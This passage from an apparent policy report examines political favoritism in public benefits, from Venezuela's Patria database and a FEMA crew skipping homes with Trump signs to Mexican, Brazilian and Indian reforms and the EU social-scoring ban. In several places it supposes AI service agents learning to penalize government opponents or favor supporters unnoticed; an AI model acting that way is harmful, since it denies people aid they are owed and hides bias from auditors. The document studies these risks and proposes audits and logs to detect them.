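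These complaints are about registration, which isn't the same as political support, since an opponent of Maduro could enroll and collect the parcel. But Urrea's doctor apparently took a refusal to enroll as a sign of disloyalty, and an AI agent could learn to do the same. If opponents are more likely to leave questions blank or refuse to share their data, an agent that penalizes incomplete files will penalize them more often, even without access to party records.

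### What the government knew about votes

For the regional elections of October 2017, Venezuela's government set up kiosks called red points beside polling stations, where people could renew their cards when they came to vote. *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections* (Penfold, 2018) reports that some voters said staff kept their cards until they had voted. By late afternoon, the staff could see who had not renewed a card and contact them. Penfold acknowledges that nobody could confirm on a wide scale that renewal required voting.

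At the presidential election in May 2018, Maduro promised a prize to voters who scanned their cards at a red point. Several people who did so later received a text message thanking them for supporting him, whichever candidate they had chosen. The evidence supports some of what voters feared or hoped, but not all of it:

| What voters had reason to believe | What Reuters found |
|---|---|
| The government knows whether I voted | The database recorded this, and government offices sent Cantv lists of employees to check |
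| The government knows whom I voted for | Current and former Cantv employees said the database did not record this |
| I will get a prize for scanning my card | Cardholders and people familiar with the system said the prizes never came |

In the city of Barinas, a woman who organized food deliveries said that government managers had told her to warn recipients that officials could trace how they voted. She recalled telling them, "We'll find out if you voted for or against." Like Argentine voters' beliefs about party workers, such a claim can work even if it is false, and it takes almost no effort to make. Officials could tell the same lie about an AI agent, and people might believe it more readily because few know what such an agent can infer.

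The number of votes the red points changed is much less clear. Penfold thinks they help explain why the ruling party won 54 percent of the vote in 2017 during an economic collapse. The main evidence is a telephone survey of 1,200 people by a team working for the opposition, and Penfold reports its central figure in two incompatible ways. In one place, 31 percent of all opposition supporters held the card and voted for the government. In another, 31 percent of the opposition supporters who held the card voted for the government, which would be fewer people.

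Penfold's other figures suggest a modest effect on turnout. Polls found that 63 percent of people registered for food parcels had voted, while official turnout was 61 percent. If the kiosks had brought many recipients out to vote, the difference should have been bigger, unless recipients would otherwise have voted much less than average. Penfold also mentions ballot stuffing as a possible explanation for the ruling party's result, which would also make the official turnout figure unreliable.

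### Patria after Maduro

American forces removed Maduro on January 3, 2026, and Delcy Rodríguez became acting president. The database survived the change, and cardholders now use it mainly through Patria, an online platform that distributes benefits. In *Watch the Watchers*, Azpúrua and Puyosa (2026) found that the country's surveillance systems, including Patria, remained fully operational and that the platform's web domain belonged to the ruling party, not a state agency. In July, Puyosa and Azpúrua (2026), in *Venezuela's Digital Repression and Surveillance System*, put the number of registered users at about 20 million, or roughly 90 percent of adults.

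Users have to update their personal information and answer random surveys to keep their benefits, according to the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency. The agency also cites a 2025 household survey in which 82 percent of households received food parcels, including 87 percent of extremely poor households and 63 percent of those that were not poor. A program this broad must feed many opponents, so it does not simply reward supporters, but most families also receive food parcels they could lose.

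After two earthquakes struck on June 24, the government opened a special registration and an emergency bonus on Patria, according to Lugo's (2026) state radio report, *Sistema Patria habilita registro especial y Bono de Contingencia 2026*. Puyosa and Azpúrua object that the government began collecting data within 48 hours, when rescue work was still minimal. But any government has to register victims to find out who needs help, so the timing is weak evidence of a political motive. The greater risk is that officials will keep records of damaged homes alongside records of party membership.

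In August the lawmaker David Uzcátegui demanded that the government abolish Patria and pay workers and pensioners through banks, according to Confirmado's *David Uzcátegui exige eliminar el Sistema Patria* (2026). Patria was still paying public employees on November 30, when it began depositing 46,250 bolívares for each, as CiudadCCS's *Sistema Patria inicia entrega de segunda parte del Ingreso Integral* reports. That deposit was about 356 times the official minimum wage, which the government has frozen at 130 bolívares.

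On December 3, National Assembly president Jorge Rodríguez promised bills within two or three weeks that would turn such bonuses into salary, according to Runrun.es' *Gobierno evalúa pasar todos los días feriados para los viernes* (2026). A legally fixed salary would probably be harder for an official to withhold than a bonus. The change would do less for people who aren't employed, and it would leave the database in place.

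None of these accounts describes an AI system choosing who gets benefits through Patria, but the government would have plenty of data for one. Azpúrua and Puyosa found that the platform can map users' relationships with other people, including people who never registered. A model could use those relationships to guess the political views of someone who has never expressed them.

### Eleven homes in Florida

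In October 2024, after Hurricane Milton, employees of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) went door to door in Lake Placid, Florida, to find people who qualified for aid. According to Wheeler's *Daily Wire Bombshell Leads To Report*, their supervisor, Marn'i Washington, told them in person and in a group chat to "avoid homes advertising Trump". Donald Trump was then the opposition's candidate for president. The crew skipped 11 homes.

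The skipped homes would have been almost impossible to notice from the totals. FEMA crews visited 744,288 homes and other sites after Hurricanes Milton and Helene, and made no contact at 555,374 of them for reasons such as safety concerns or private property signs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FEMA crew broke law by skipping homes with Trump signs* (2026). Another 11 homes did not stand out when three quarters of all sites were in that category. The skipping became known because several crew members complained and some told the Daily Wire, a conservative news site, which published the story that November.

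The crew logged the homes under ordinary categories such as "Private Property", but gave the real reason in a notes field, in one case writing "Trump sign no entry per leadership." FEMA did not require senior staff to review these notes. Auditors pointed out that such a review could have uncovered the problem earlier (Government Executive, *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes*, 2026).

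Washington said the order came from her superiors, but investigators found no such order. She also said she was protecting her staff, who had faced threats. In 2026 she told *The Washington Post* that her team had avoided only homes that had both a Trump sign and another indication of hostility, such as a threat to shoot trespassers. The Washington Examiner's *FEMA under Biden politically discriminated against Americans* reports that she said workers also skipped homes with signs for Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. The notes inspectors found all mentioned Trump.

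### Three inquiries into the same agency

Later inquiries reached conclusions that sound contradictory, largely because they asked different questions:

| Inquiry | What it examined | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Internal and federal investigations, ending in spring 2025 | Whether FEMA had denied aid for political reasons in the 2024 hurricane season | The supervisor acted illegally, but there was no evidence of a systemic problem |
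| Privacy Office of the Department of Homeland Security, October 2025 | Whether FEMA workers had recorded people's politics over four years | FEMA broke privacy law and bypassed homes, in a pattern going back to 2021 |
| The department's inspector general, August 2026 | Whether crews had skipped homes for political reasons | One crew skipped 11 homes, and inspectors could not check other disasters |

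The second inquiry found about 100 notes it classified as political, out of tens of thousands of cases. Cohen's *An investigation into FEMA didn’t fit Trump’s narrative* reports that most were about gun signs and only 15 mentioned Trump. The department also said that at least 20 homes had missed out on initial help after Milton, according to The Post Millennial's *Biden era FEMA workers felt unsafe at Trump supporters homes*. That is nearly twice the inspector general's later count. Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, called the bias "systematic". About 100 notes are too few to support that claim, especially since a household with a note about a gun sign may still have received aid.

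No one can rule it out either. In March 2025, inspectors asked for records of other disasters, and FEMA delayed access. In September, the contractor shut down the system that held the records because Noem had not acted on FEMA's request to fund the contract. An office that depends on a software company to store an AI agent's logs could lose them the same way, even if no one deletes them.

The incident was political discrimination, but not clientelism in the usual sense. There is no evidence that Washington wanted votes, and nobody offered residents aid in exchange for taking down their signs. Still, an AI agent could plausibly go wrong in a similar way. Suppose an agent learns from field notes to send staff only to homes where they will be safe. If Trump signs appear in the notes alongside hostile encounters, the agent may start avoiding Trump supporters, even though most of those it avoids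 have threatened nobody.

The DHS Privacy Office (2025) recommended that FEMA forbid staff to treat political beliefs as a safety issue and replace free-text notes with dropdown menus. Menus would keep politics out of the records and away from any AI system that reads them. But they would also have hidden this incident, because the crew had already chosen harmless categories and only the notes showed what they had done. A better option would be to keep written reasons in a log that auditors can read and the AI system can't.

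FEMA has since ended its door-to-door visits. Staff now help people at fixed sites, which state and local officials choose using what FEMA calls "a data-informed approach". Although this stops supervisors from skipping individual houses, whoever controls the choice of sites can still leave out a whole neighborhood.

### Hurricane aid before an election

In an early paper, the political scientist Jowei Chen accused FEMA of favoring Republican voters on a far larger scale in 2004, twenty years before Milton. The agency gave Florida residents $1.2 billion after that summer's hurricanes, according to an abstract that Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Victor, Spoils, Etc* reproduces, and George W. Bush, a Republican, won reelection that November. Chen traced where the recipients lived and found that FEMA treated applicants from Republican neighborhoods much more favorably than others, even after adjusting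 for storm severity, home values and demographics.

According to Good Authority's *Did the Bush Administration Buy Votes with FEMA Aid*, Chen also estimated that every $16,800 of aid won Bush one more vote among core Republicans, and that aid didn't sway Democrats and moderates. At that price, the whole $1.2 billion could have bought at most about 71,000 votes, far fewer than Bush's winning margin of about 381,000 in Florida. That is a terrible price for a vote, but a party might still accept it when the government pays.

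The published version of the research complicates the accusation. *Voter Partisanship and the Effect of Distributive Spending on Political Participation* (Chen 2013) linked individual aid awards to turnout in 2002 and 2004. Aid made the governing party's voters more likely to vote and the opposition's voters less likely to. The explanation is that opponents who receive help are less motivated to remove the government. If so, the Bush administration also stood to gain electorally from helping Democrats.

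Nobody found an order to favor Republicans, and the gap in Chen's data could come from something the adjustments missed, such as damage that storm severity doesn't capture or differences in insurance. The Lake Placid case includes an explicit instruction but involves only 11 homes. That instruction became known because workers objected. If the pattern in Chen's data was favoritism, it could have existed without any single worker seeing it. An AI agent that had learned a slight preference would produce a pattern more like Chen's, and staff complaints would be a poor way to find it.

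Government Executive cites a March 2026 media report that President Trump had approved 89 percent of disaster aid requests from states with a Republican governor and two Republican senators, and 23 percent from states with Democratic leadership. These percentages don't account for how much damage each state suffered, so individual decisions that went against FEMA's advice are more informative. According to Cohen, Trump gave Missouri $2.5 million although FEMA had recommended a denial because the damage was below its threshold. He turned down Maryland and Washington, both led by Democrats, although their damage was far above the threshold and FEMA's staff had recommended approval.

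A benefits office that uses an AI agent could run this check on every case. If officials can overrule the agent, the log should record both its recommendation and the final decision, because officials could use overrides to favor the mayor's supporters even if the agent is even-handed.

### Protection and leniency as political favors

Police protection is also a benefit that a government can withhold, although people don't have to apply for it. Steven Wilkinson's *Votes and Violence* (2004) examines why some Indian states stop riots between Hindus and Muslims quickly while others let them continue. State governments control the police, and Wilkinson argues that these governments order the police to protect Muslims when they need Muslim votes, either because Muslims already support the governing party or because so many parties are competing that Muslim voters could decide who governs.

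Weak police forces don't explain the pattern well. Bihar, one of India's poorest states, was good at preventing riots when its government relied on Muslim support. Software that sends police to the right street faster would therefore not help much where the government wants officers to arrive late. In Wilkinson's argument, the need for votes protected people in some states and left them exposed in others.

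Officials can also do people a favor by not enforcing the law against them. In *Forbearance as Redistribution* (2017), a study of squatters and street vendors in Bogotá, Lima and Santiago, Alisha Holland calls this leniency "forbearance" when a government chooses it and can withdraw it. Politicians who depend on poor voters often tolerate illegal stalls and houses because enforcing the law would lose them votes. A tolerated stall remains illegal, so its owner can never be sure of keeping it. Forbearance becomes clientelism if the police remove only the stalls of opposition supporters, but not if they tolerate every stall in a poor district.

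Suppose a city uses cameras and AI to detect illegal stalls. There are 200 in a district loyal to the mayor and 200 in an opposition district, and the system detects 150 in each. Officials cancel 90 of the fines in the loyal district and 15 in the other. Vendors in the loyal district pay 60 fines and those in the opposition district pay 135, although the AI worked equally well in both. Testing the detection system would not reveal this favoritism, so an auditor would need the record of canceled fines.

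Automation might make this favoritism easier to expose, because a camera system creates a file that someone has to close, whereas an inspector can look away without leaving a trace. But officials can also use those files as a threat. A mayor with a list of every violation a vendor has committed could revive the fines if the vendor puts up an opposition poster.

### Policing systems that use AI

The best-documented cases of political use of AI in policing concern whom the police pursue. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) describes a study of six systems by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez. One of the systems, Sfera, lets Moscow Metro passengers pay by facial recognition. Russian police have used it to identify people who had taken part in antigovernment protests and arrest them before the next planned demonstration.

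Venezuela's emergency response system, VEN911, includes camera networks with facial recognition, and Azpúrua and Puyosa report that the authorities use it to identify dissidents. According to the EUAA, the mayor of Chacao, a municipality in Caracas, has said that its more than 310 cameras can detect "irregular events" such as demonstrations. Venezuela's VenApp began in 2022 as an app for reporting problems such as broken water pipes. In August 2024, after a disputed presidential election, the government added a way for users to report protests and dissidents.

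These cases are repression more than clientelism, since the people affected lose their freedom and not just a benefit. None of the accounts describes AI that answers supporters' emergency calls first, or sends fewer patrols to opposition neighborhoods to leave them unprotected. Sania, Ziosi and Barez also studied American license plate readers from the company Flock Safety and British vans with facial recognition, and Bernard's summary mentions no political selection in either. This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers could find out more about the technology behind a police platform in Xinjiang, China, than about Flock's cameras.

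A city that uses AI to rank emergency calls could still test it for favoritism. Auditors could run recordings of old calls through a copy of the system, since fake calls to the live system could delay an ambulance. They would swap the addresses between loyal and opposition neighborhoods at the same distance from the station. If a call about chest pain ranks lower with an opposition address, the ranking is biased. The neighborhoods may also differ in income or ethnicity, so the auditors would need to compare several pairs of neighborhoods to tell political favoritism from demographic bias.

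Patrols are harder to test for favoritism because past policing shapes the data. A model that sends patrols where police have recorded crime will neglect a neighborhood whose residents have stopped calling. If they stopped because the police never came, the model will continue the neglect after the official who started it has left.

### Automatic payments before the midterms

Shortly before the American midterm elections, Moynihan and Herd (2026) argued in *Automating the Bribe State* that even a payment that reaches everyone who is eligible can serve a political purpose. They say the Trump administration used automation to send money to some families while adding paperwork for the most vulnerable.

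Their main example is a payment to people who had bought subsidized health insurance through the federal exchange. The government already had their records, so nobody had to apply. Seven in ten payments went to 13 states, where eight of the nine most competitive Senate races were taking place. In a letter sent with the payments, Trump took credit for them. Separately, 20 million older people received $90 each from a Medicare fund, about $1.8 billion in total.

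The administration gave other reasons. Trump's letter blamed the Biden administration for overcharging people, which would make the insurance payment a refund, and the $90 was supposed to help with medical costs. The administration has defended stricter eligibility checks in programs such as Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes, as a way to prevent fraud and waste. Moynihan and Herd note that where the insurance payments went partly depends on which states use the federal exchange. A fair test would compare each state's share of the payments with its share of eligible customers. If the shares match, officials did not target battleground states within the program, although they may still have chosen the program because of where its customers live.

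Publicly announced transfers like these are not clientelism under the usual definitions. An older person gets the same $90 whether they vote for the Democrats or the Republicans, and nobody can take it back. Governments of all parties like to send money before elections, and voters may reasonably reward a government for doing something they want.

The objection works less well against some of Trump's promises. He told voters in Kansas that he would relax rules on ethanol only if they reelected a Republican senator, saying, "I'm only doing it for him." This makes a benefit depend on political support, but what matters is the statewide result, so a farmer who voted for the Democrat would still benefit if the Republican won. Singapore's government once did much the same when it tied housing upgrades to the votes of apartment blocks.

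Automation matters most in this argument because of how it combines with paperwork. Suppose one program pays automatically and reaches 98 percent of eligible people, while another requires forms and reaches 60 percent. Each has 1,000 eligible people, but government supporters make up 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second:

| | Supporters who receive the benefit | Opponents who receive the benefit |
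|---|---|---|
| Automatic program | 588 of 600 | 392 of 400 |
| Program with forms | 240 of 400 | 360 of 600 |
| Both together | 828 of 1,000 | 752 of 1,000 |

Supporters end up almost 8 points ahead even though neither program treats them differently from opponents. A paired test of either program's AI agent would therefore find no difference in treatment. If the favoritism was deliberate, it lies in the choice of which program to automate. Automating the second program as well would remove the gap in this example, and Moynihan and Herd see a strong case for more automatic payments.

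### How cases come to light

These cases came to light in different ways. Hackers and former employees revealed what was in the Venezuelan database, FEMA workers reported their supervisor, and Chen analyzed aid records already in government files. Trump made his offer to Kansas voters in public. The cases show that officials have collected political data alongside benefit records, that a single supervisor can order political discrimination, and that a harmless-sounding category in a log can conceal it.

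Case reports can't establish how common these practices are. Five exposed cases could mean that 10 offices ran such schemes if half get exposed, or 500 if only 1 percent do. The count of 11 homes in Florida has the same limitation. Those homes amount to about 1 in 68,000 of the sites FEMA visited, but inspectors could count only the homes where someone had written down the political reason.

AI could also make favoritism less likely to be exposed. The FEMA order failed partly because a crew had to carry it out, and some of the crew were appalled by it. If a supervisor had entered the same instruction into software that planned the crew's route, the workers would have driven past the 11 homes without knowing there was anything to report.

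## Evaluations of reforms that weakened clientelism

The FEMA workers exposed their supervisor's order only after the crew had skipped the homes. Some reforms act earlier, by making such orders impossible to carry out or not worth giving. A clientelist deal usually requires a citizen who needs the benefit, an official with the discretion to withhold it, some way to monitor support, and little risk of punishment for the official. Studies in Mexico, Brazil and India have measured the effects of reforms that changed one of these conditions, or estimated the effects such reforms would have. None of the reforms involved AI, and an AI service agent would change only some of these conditions.

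### From Pronasol to Progresa

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) governed Mexico from 1929 to 2000. In the early 1990s its main antipoverty program, Pronasol, paid for public works, scholarships and small loans, and gave officials wide discretion over where the money went. *The Political Logic of Poverty Relief* found that the program's targeted transfers favored places the PRI held. According to *Do Old Habits Die Hard?*, critics called Pronasol a scheme to win votes for the party. President Ernesto Zedillo, also of the PRI, replaced it with Progresa and insisted that the new program had no political agenda.

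Under Progresa, the program described earlier, the federal government paid mothers through bank cards. Federal officials used census data to find the poorest localities, surveyed the households there and calculated from the answers which ones qualified. A mayor could no longer add a friend to the list or hold back an opponent's money, so local brokers had little left to offer in exchange for votes. The program also survived when the PRI lost the presidency in 2000 and when the party returned to power in 2012, which suggests that neither the PRI nor its opponents saw the program as the other side's political machine.

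Progresa reduced discretion, and an AI agent could do the same if it only explained the rules and paid the amounts that ordinary software calculated. But Progresa also took decisions away from local politicians. When a town hall buys an AI agent, decisions may instead move from clerks to the mayor's office. Colombia's poverty score, for which municipalities ran the interviews, shows why it matters who controls the information as well as who controls the formula.

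### Votes for a fair program

A program can follow its rules and still help the party that created it. De la O (2013) compared villages that the government had randomly assigned to join Progresa earlier or later, and concluded that the program helped the PRI mobilize its supporters. But Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020) reanalyzed the evidence with corrected data and found no effect on support for the governing party.

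Even if De la O is right, the extra votes are not evidence of clientelism, because families qualified for Progresa whether or not they supported the PRI. Similarly, an auditor can learn little from a rise in the mayor's vote share after a town introduces an AI agent, because people may simply like the faster service. The auditor needs a way to distinguish gratitude for a good program from dependence on whoever runs it.

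Larreguy, Marshall and Trucco (2018), in *Breaking Clientelism or Rewarding Incumbents?*, studied squatters in Mexican cities. Municipal officials and brokers protected squatters from eviction and expected political support in return. Squatters also needed brokers to get piped water, because they had no legal right to it, and to get into federal programs, because they often had no proof of residence. A federal agency, CORETT, began offering them ownership in 1973. It expropriated the land, compensated the communities that owned it and sold each household a title for about $35 to $70. By 2008 it had reached 2.2 million households.

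Voters who are grateful for a property title should reward the party that gave it to them, even after that party leaves office. If voters instead support whichever party can currently evict them, a title should free them to vote against it. Larreguy and colleagues looked for both patterns in elections from 1994 to 2013 by comparing how votes changed as titles reached different precincts at different times.

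Where the share of voters with titles rose by 28 percentage points, the vote share of the party running the municipality fell by about 1.5 points. In federal elections, titles had no clear average effect. They weakened every governing party's hold on voters, but voters rewarded the party that had held the presidency when their titles arrived, which roughly offset the loss. CORETT officials encouraged this gratitude, sometimes delaying a handover so that the president could present the titles in person.

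The agency didn't title precincts in random order, but the local governing party's vote had not been falling unusually fast in places about to receive titles. Larreguy and colleagues also found little sign that owning property had moved people toward right-wing parties. The effect of titling on the governing party's vote is modest, however. If it grew in proportion to the number of titles, giving one to every voter in a precinct would lower that vote by only about 5 points.

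Auditors could use the same reasoning if many towns adopted AI agents. Applicants who keep supporting the party that introduced the agent may do so out of gratitude. If their support instead moves to whichever party takes over the agent, they probably feel dependent on whoever controls it.

### Benefits that are hard to take back

Land titles weakened clientelism partly because local politicians could not easily take them away. Castaneda Dower and Pfutze studied a separate titling program in rural Mexico, using data on more than 10,000 municipal elections. They argue that insecure land rights are useful to a government mainly for threatening disloyal voters rather than rewarding loyal ones. A patron who relies on such threats may never hand out anything, so an auditor who looks only for gifts would miss this form of clientelism.

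Most welfare benefits are easier to take away than a land title, and an AI agent could make them easier still. A clerk may have time to recheck a family's eligibility once a year, but an agent could do it every night, and each check is an opportunity to cut off a payment. An office could limit the use of these checks as a threat by granting benefits for a fixed period and requiring a written reason to reopen a case early. Some families would keep a benefit for a few months after their income had risen, but the mayor would have one less way to frighten the other recipients.

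### When families need politicians less

Even an official with complete discretion has little power over people who don't need help. In a survey of poor rural households without reliable drinking water in Brazil's dry northeast, 21 percent of respondents said they had asked a local candidate for a private favor in 2012, an election year. A third of the requests involved health care and a quarter involved water.

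For *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022) randomly chose neighborhoods where households would receive a cistern, a concrete tank that stores up to 16,000 liters of rain or trucked water. A nongovernmental organization built the tanks with foreign aid money, and local politicians had no say in who got one. The study covered 1,308 households in 40 municipalities.

In the neighborhoods assigned cisterns, the share of people who asked politicians for private favors fell by 3 percentage points, or 17 percent. The drop was about the same in the election year and the year after. It remained when the researchers left out requests for water, so the cisterns also reduced requests for other favors. The researchers treated people who had talked with a local politician at least once a month before the campaign as likely clients. Requests from this group fell by 38 percent,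 while other people's requests hardly changed.

Brazil assigns each voter to a particular voting machine and publishes the results by machine, so the researchers could also study votes without asking anyone how they had voted. Machines in the same polling place served different numbers of people from the cistern neighborhoods, partly because of the random assignment of cisterns. For each additional person from those neighborhoods, a mayor running for reelection received about 0.1 fewer votes, which is equivalent to a 10-percentage-point drop in that person's chance of voting for the mayor.

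That effect is surprisingly large for a water tank. By late 2012, 67.5 percent of the households assigned a cistern had one, but so did 20.2 percent of the comparison group, who got theirs elsewhere. If the tanks alone caused the drop, they must have changed the votes of about one in five people who gained one. Bobonis and colleagues explain this by comparing clientelism to insurance. Families give their vote at every election but ask for help only when something goes wrong, so losing interest in the insurance can affect more votes than requests. The estimate is also imprecise, and the true effect could be much smaller.

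The evidence on requests is stronger. Politicians visited both groups equally often and offered them gifts at similar rates, and people with cisterns didn't think less of their mayor. Ma, Monpetit and Nordstrom reproduced the results in 2023 but questioned whether the effect was concentrated among likely clients. In their *Response to "A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)"*, Bobonis and colleagues report that the effect is still concentrated among them under a stricter definition of a client. A larger program might lead mayors who lost thousands of clients to look for something else to trade, but the experiment was too small to show how they would react. It built only about 14 cisterns in each municipality, and the average municipality had 49,000 people.

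A family behind on its rent is just as desperate whether a clerk or an AI agent reads its application. The cisterns helped because they gave families a source of water that the mayor didn't control. In the earlier detection-threshold example, halving the value of what the voter could lose doubled the chance of detection that the mayor needed. Where a mayor controls the AI agent, a national hardship fund could similarly reduce what families could lose by defying the mayor, as long as the fund doesn't use the same agent to choose recipients.

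### Hidden votes and visible flags

Brazil also made individual votes harder to monitor when it became the first country to vote entirely by machine in 2000. Clientelism continued, partly because people found other ways to show their loyalty. Nearly half of the respondents in the cistern survey had publicly declared support for a candidate in 2012, for example by wearing a sticker, hanging a flag on their house or displaying a candidate's materials at a rally. Bobonis and colleagues describe these displays as costly signals, because the winner may refuse favors to people who declared support for a rival.

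AI could undo much of what the voting machines achieved. A party worker has to walk down the street to see the flags, but a system with access to photographs or social media could record them for a whole city, and changing how people vote would not prevent this.

In the Brazilian survey, displays of support were more common where less rain had fallen and people needed more help. If an auditor finds that an AI agent gives more aid to households with party flags, the agent may be rewarding loyalty, or it may be responding correctly to drought. The auditor can tell which only by comparing households with the same need.

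### Audits by lottery

From 2003 to 2015, Brazil's federal government held televised lotteries to choose municipalities for anticorruption audits. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors examined how each had spent federal money, checked whether projects existed and published their findings. Earlier research had found that an audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent, mainly because mayors feared legal action. The auditors weren't looking for clientelism, but *Does Combating Corruption Reduce Clientelism?* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2023) found that it fell too. The study used an expanded version of the cistern survey, which covered 15 municipalities that had been audited and 25 that hadn't.

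| What people reported | Without an audit | Estimated effect of an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Received a gift during a campaign visit | 5.9% | −3.0 points |
| Received a promise of a gift during a campaign visit | 19.6% | +1.0 point, which could be chance |
| Asked a politician for a private favor | 14.0% | −3.0 points |
| Asked for a favor and received it | 8.9% | −3.9 points |
| Talked with a politician at least monthly before the campaign | 19.7% | −8.3 points |

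Bobonis and colleagues think that citizens in municipalities with an audit became less willing to sell their votes. Their main evidence is that the average gift was worth about 39 percent more there than in other municipalities, as would happen if sellers were harder to find. If politicians had wanted fewer votes, the price should have fallen. The researchers found no sign that fear of punishment explained the change, since municipalities with an audit had no more legal actions or convictions than the others.

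This evidence is suggestive at best. Only 195 people reported the value of a gift, and the average would also have risen if nervous mayors had stopped giving small gifts first. But answers to other questions support the explanation. People in municipalities with an audit rated the candidates as less honest, and fewer of them said they would sell their vote for 100 reais (about $50) or less.

The effects also faded. Audits during the latest mayoral term reduced requests by 4.9 points, while older audits had an effect close to zero. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 15 municipalities to study. Auditors would have even more reason to return often to an AI agent, since any update can change its behavior, but repeating a test on an agent is much cheaper than sending a team to a remote town. Auditors could also keep the lottery, choosing files and weeks at random so that the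 mayor's staff can't clean up only the ones they expect an inspector to see.

Impunity is the condition that an AI agent complicates most. An agent may not fear prison or losing an election, so an audit can't be expected to deter it as it would a mayor. Audits can still deter the mayor and the technicians who configure the agent, but only if auditors can trace a biased decision to the person who caused it, which requires a record of who changed the instructions and when. If the agent learned the bias from data, there may be no such person, and the threat of punishment works only if someone is responsible for testing the agent.

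Public distrust seems to have helped in Brazil, and it's good if voters refuse a campaign gift after reading about corruption. At a benefits office, though, distrust could do harm if hungry families stop applying for food assistance after reading that the town's AI agent is biased. An office that publishes such a finding should offer people another way to apply. Some Brazilians may also have lost help, since many of the favors they had asked for were health care or water. The earlier research estimated that audits reduced corruption by about 355,000 reais a year in each municipality, while Bobonis and colleagues estimate that campaign gifts fell by only about 85,000. But the money that mayors no longer stole didn't necessarily reach the people who lost a favor.

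### When discretion reaches the poor

A study from India qualifies the Mexican evidence in favor of formulas. In rural West Bengal, elected village councils distribute public works jobs, housing subsidies and cards for cheap grain. Officials at higher levels set each council's budget without stated criteria, and they have used this freedom politically. *How Do Voters Respond to Welfare Vis-a-Vis Public Good Programs?* (Bardhan, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) found that when new district boundaries changed electoral competition, these officials altered the allocations for household benefits but not those for local public goods. Voters also rewarded politicians only for the household benefits.

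Mookherjee and Nath (2023), in *Clientelistic politics and pro-poor targeting*, asked whether poor people would have done better if a formula had set the councils' budgets. They used surveys of about 2,400 households covering 1998 to 2008, and counted a household as ultra-poor if it owned no land, its head had no schooling, and it belonged to a disadvantaged caste or tribe. Benefits leaned strongly toward the poor despite the politics involved. Ultra-poor households made up 8.5 percent of the sample but received 18.4 percent of the public works jobs.

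The researchers then estimated what would have happened under a formula that a state commission had recommended. The formula used seven village characteristics, such as population and female illiteracy, and would have sent a smaller share of the money to poor villages than the officials did. Poor households would have received slightly fewer benefits or about the same, depending on the method of calculation. Even the best weighting of the seven characteristics would have raised the ultra-poor's share of jobs only from 18.4 to 19.2 percent.

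Mookherjee and Nath attribute this partly to local officials knowing more about who was in need than the formula could capture. Clientelism itself may also have helped. Poor households' political support responded more to benefits than other households' did, which gave politicians who wanted votes a reason to spend on the poor.

This is good evidence against assuming that any formula is better than any official, but not against a program like Progresa. Under both systems that Mookherjee and Nath compared, village councils still chose the households, so only the division of money between villages changed. UNU-WIDER's *Clientelism and targeting of welfare benefits* explains that a realistic formula for West Bengal would have had to use rough measures of need and leave the final choice to local officials. Better data could change the result, and Mookherjee and Nath note that studies in Brazil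 and southern India found larger gains from formulas. But clear rules can also fail the poor. Díaz-Cayeros and Magaloni (2009) describe Latin American social insurance programs that in effect make poor people pay for benefits to the rich.

The study also measures how much reached the poor, not which poor people received it. An official who knows that a family's harvest failed probably also knows which party the family supports, and can use both facts in the same decision. Suppose a town has 60 grants and 100 very poor families, half of them supporters of the mayor and half opponents:

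| Who decides | Grants to very poor supporters | Grants to very poor opponents | Grants to better-off families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials with local knowledge | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 10 |
| A rough formula | 21 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 18 |

The officials give grants to 50 very poor families and the formula gives them to 42, so the officials would do better in a study of poverty targeting. But a very poor opponent has a 20 percent chance of a grant under the officials and a 42 percent chance under the formula. An auditor has to check both how many grants reach the poor and whether equally poor supporters and opponents have the same chance of getting one.

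An AI agent might combine the advantages of both. It can read a letter about a failed harvest, which a formula with seven measures can't take into account, and it doesn't need to know the family personally. But the family may also reveal its politics, perhaps by mentioning that the father lost his job after signing a petition. Deleting that sentence would also remove the reason the family has no income. Giving an agent more local knowledge therefore gives it more opportunity for favoritism, even if nobody intends it.

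The office can limit the risk by distributing most of the money by formula and letting the agent use a small reserve for hardship that the formula misses. If the reserve is 10 percent of the fund, favoritism by the agent can directly affect only that 10 percent. The office could also have independent caseworkers visit a random sample of applicants to find out how poor they are. If the reserve reaches no more of the very poor than the formula would have, the office can abolish it without making them worse off.

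## Legal rules and outside checks on AI service agents

Brazil's audits could worry mayors because corruption was already a crime. European and American laws also forbid many kinds of political favoritism in public services, and they usually apply whether a clerk or an AI agent makes the decision. These laws work best against an official who gave an order or kept a list, and are much weaker against an agent that learned on its own to favor the mayor's supporters.

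### The European ban on social scoring

The European Union's AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list three conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. First, someone must sell or use an AI system. Second, the system must evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behavior or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. Third, the resulting score must lead to worse treatment that is unjustified, is out of proportion to what the person did, or happens in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

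A town that ranked families for housing by how often they attended the mayor's rallies would almost certainly break this ban. The Commission interprets the ban broadly, so singling people out for extra fraud checks counts as worse treatment, and rewarding a favored group can too, because it leaves everyone else worse off. A caseworker's signature doesn't make the practice legal if the score played an important enough part in the decision. When regulators investigate, the developer and the office using the system must show that it is legitimate.

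But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and the ban has gaps. It covers evaluating people "over a certain period of time", so it may not apply to an agent that recommends a refusal because of a complaint about the mayor in a single letter. Police can still score people using data relevant to fighting crime, if the consequences are proportionate and lawful. Enforcement is also unproven. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that regulators had not announced any action under the ban, and each member state decides to what extent it will fine its own public authorities.

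### Duties that begin in 2027 or later

The EU AI Act permits other sensitive uses of AI but classes them as high-risk. Annex III lists systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or that grant, reduce or reclaim them. Developers and offices will have to manage these systems' risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight.

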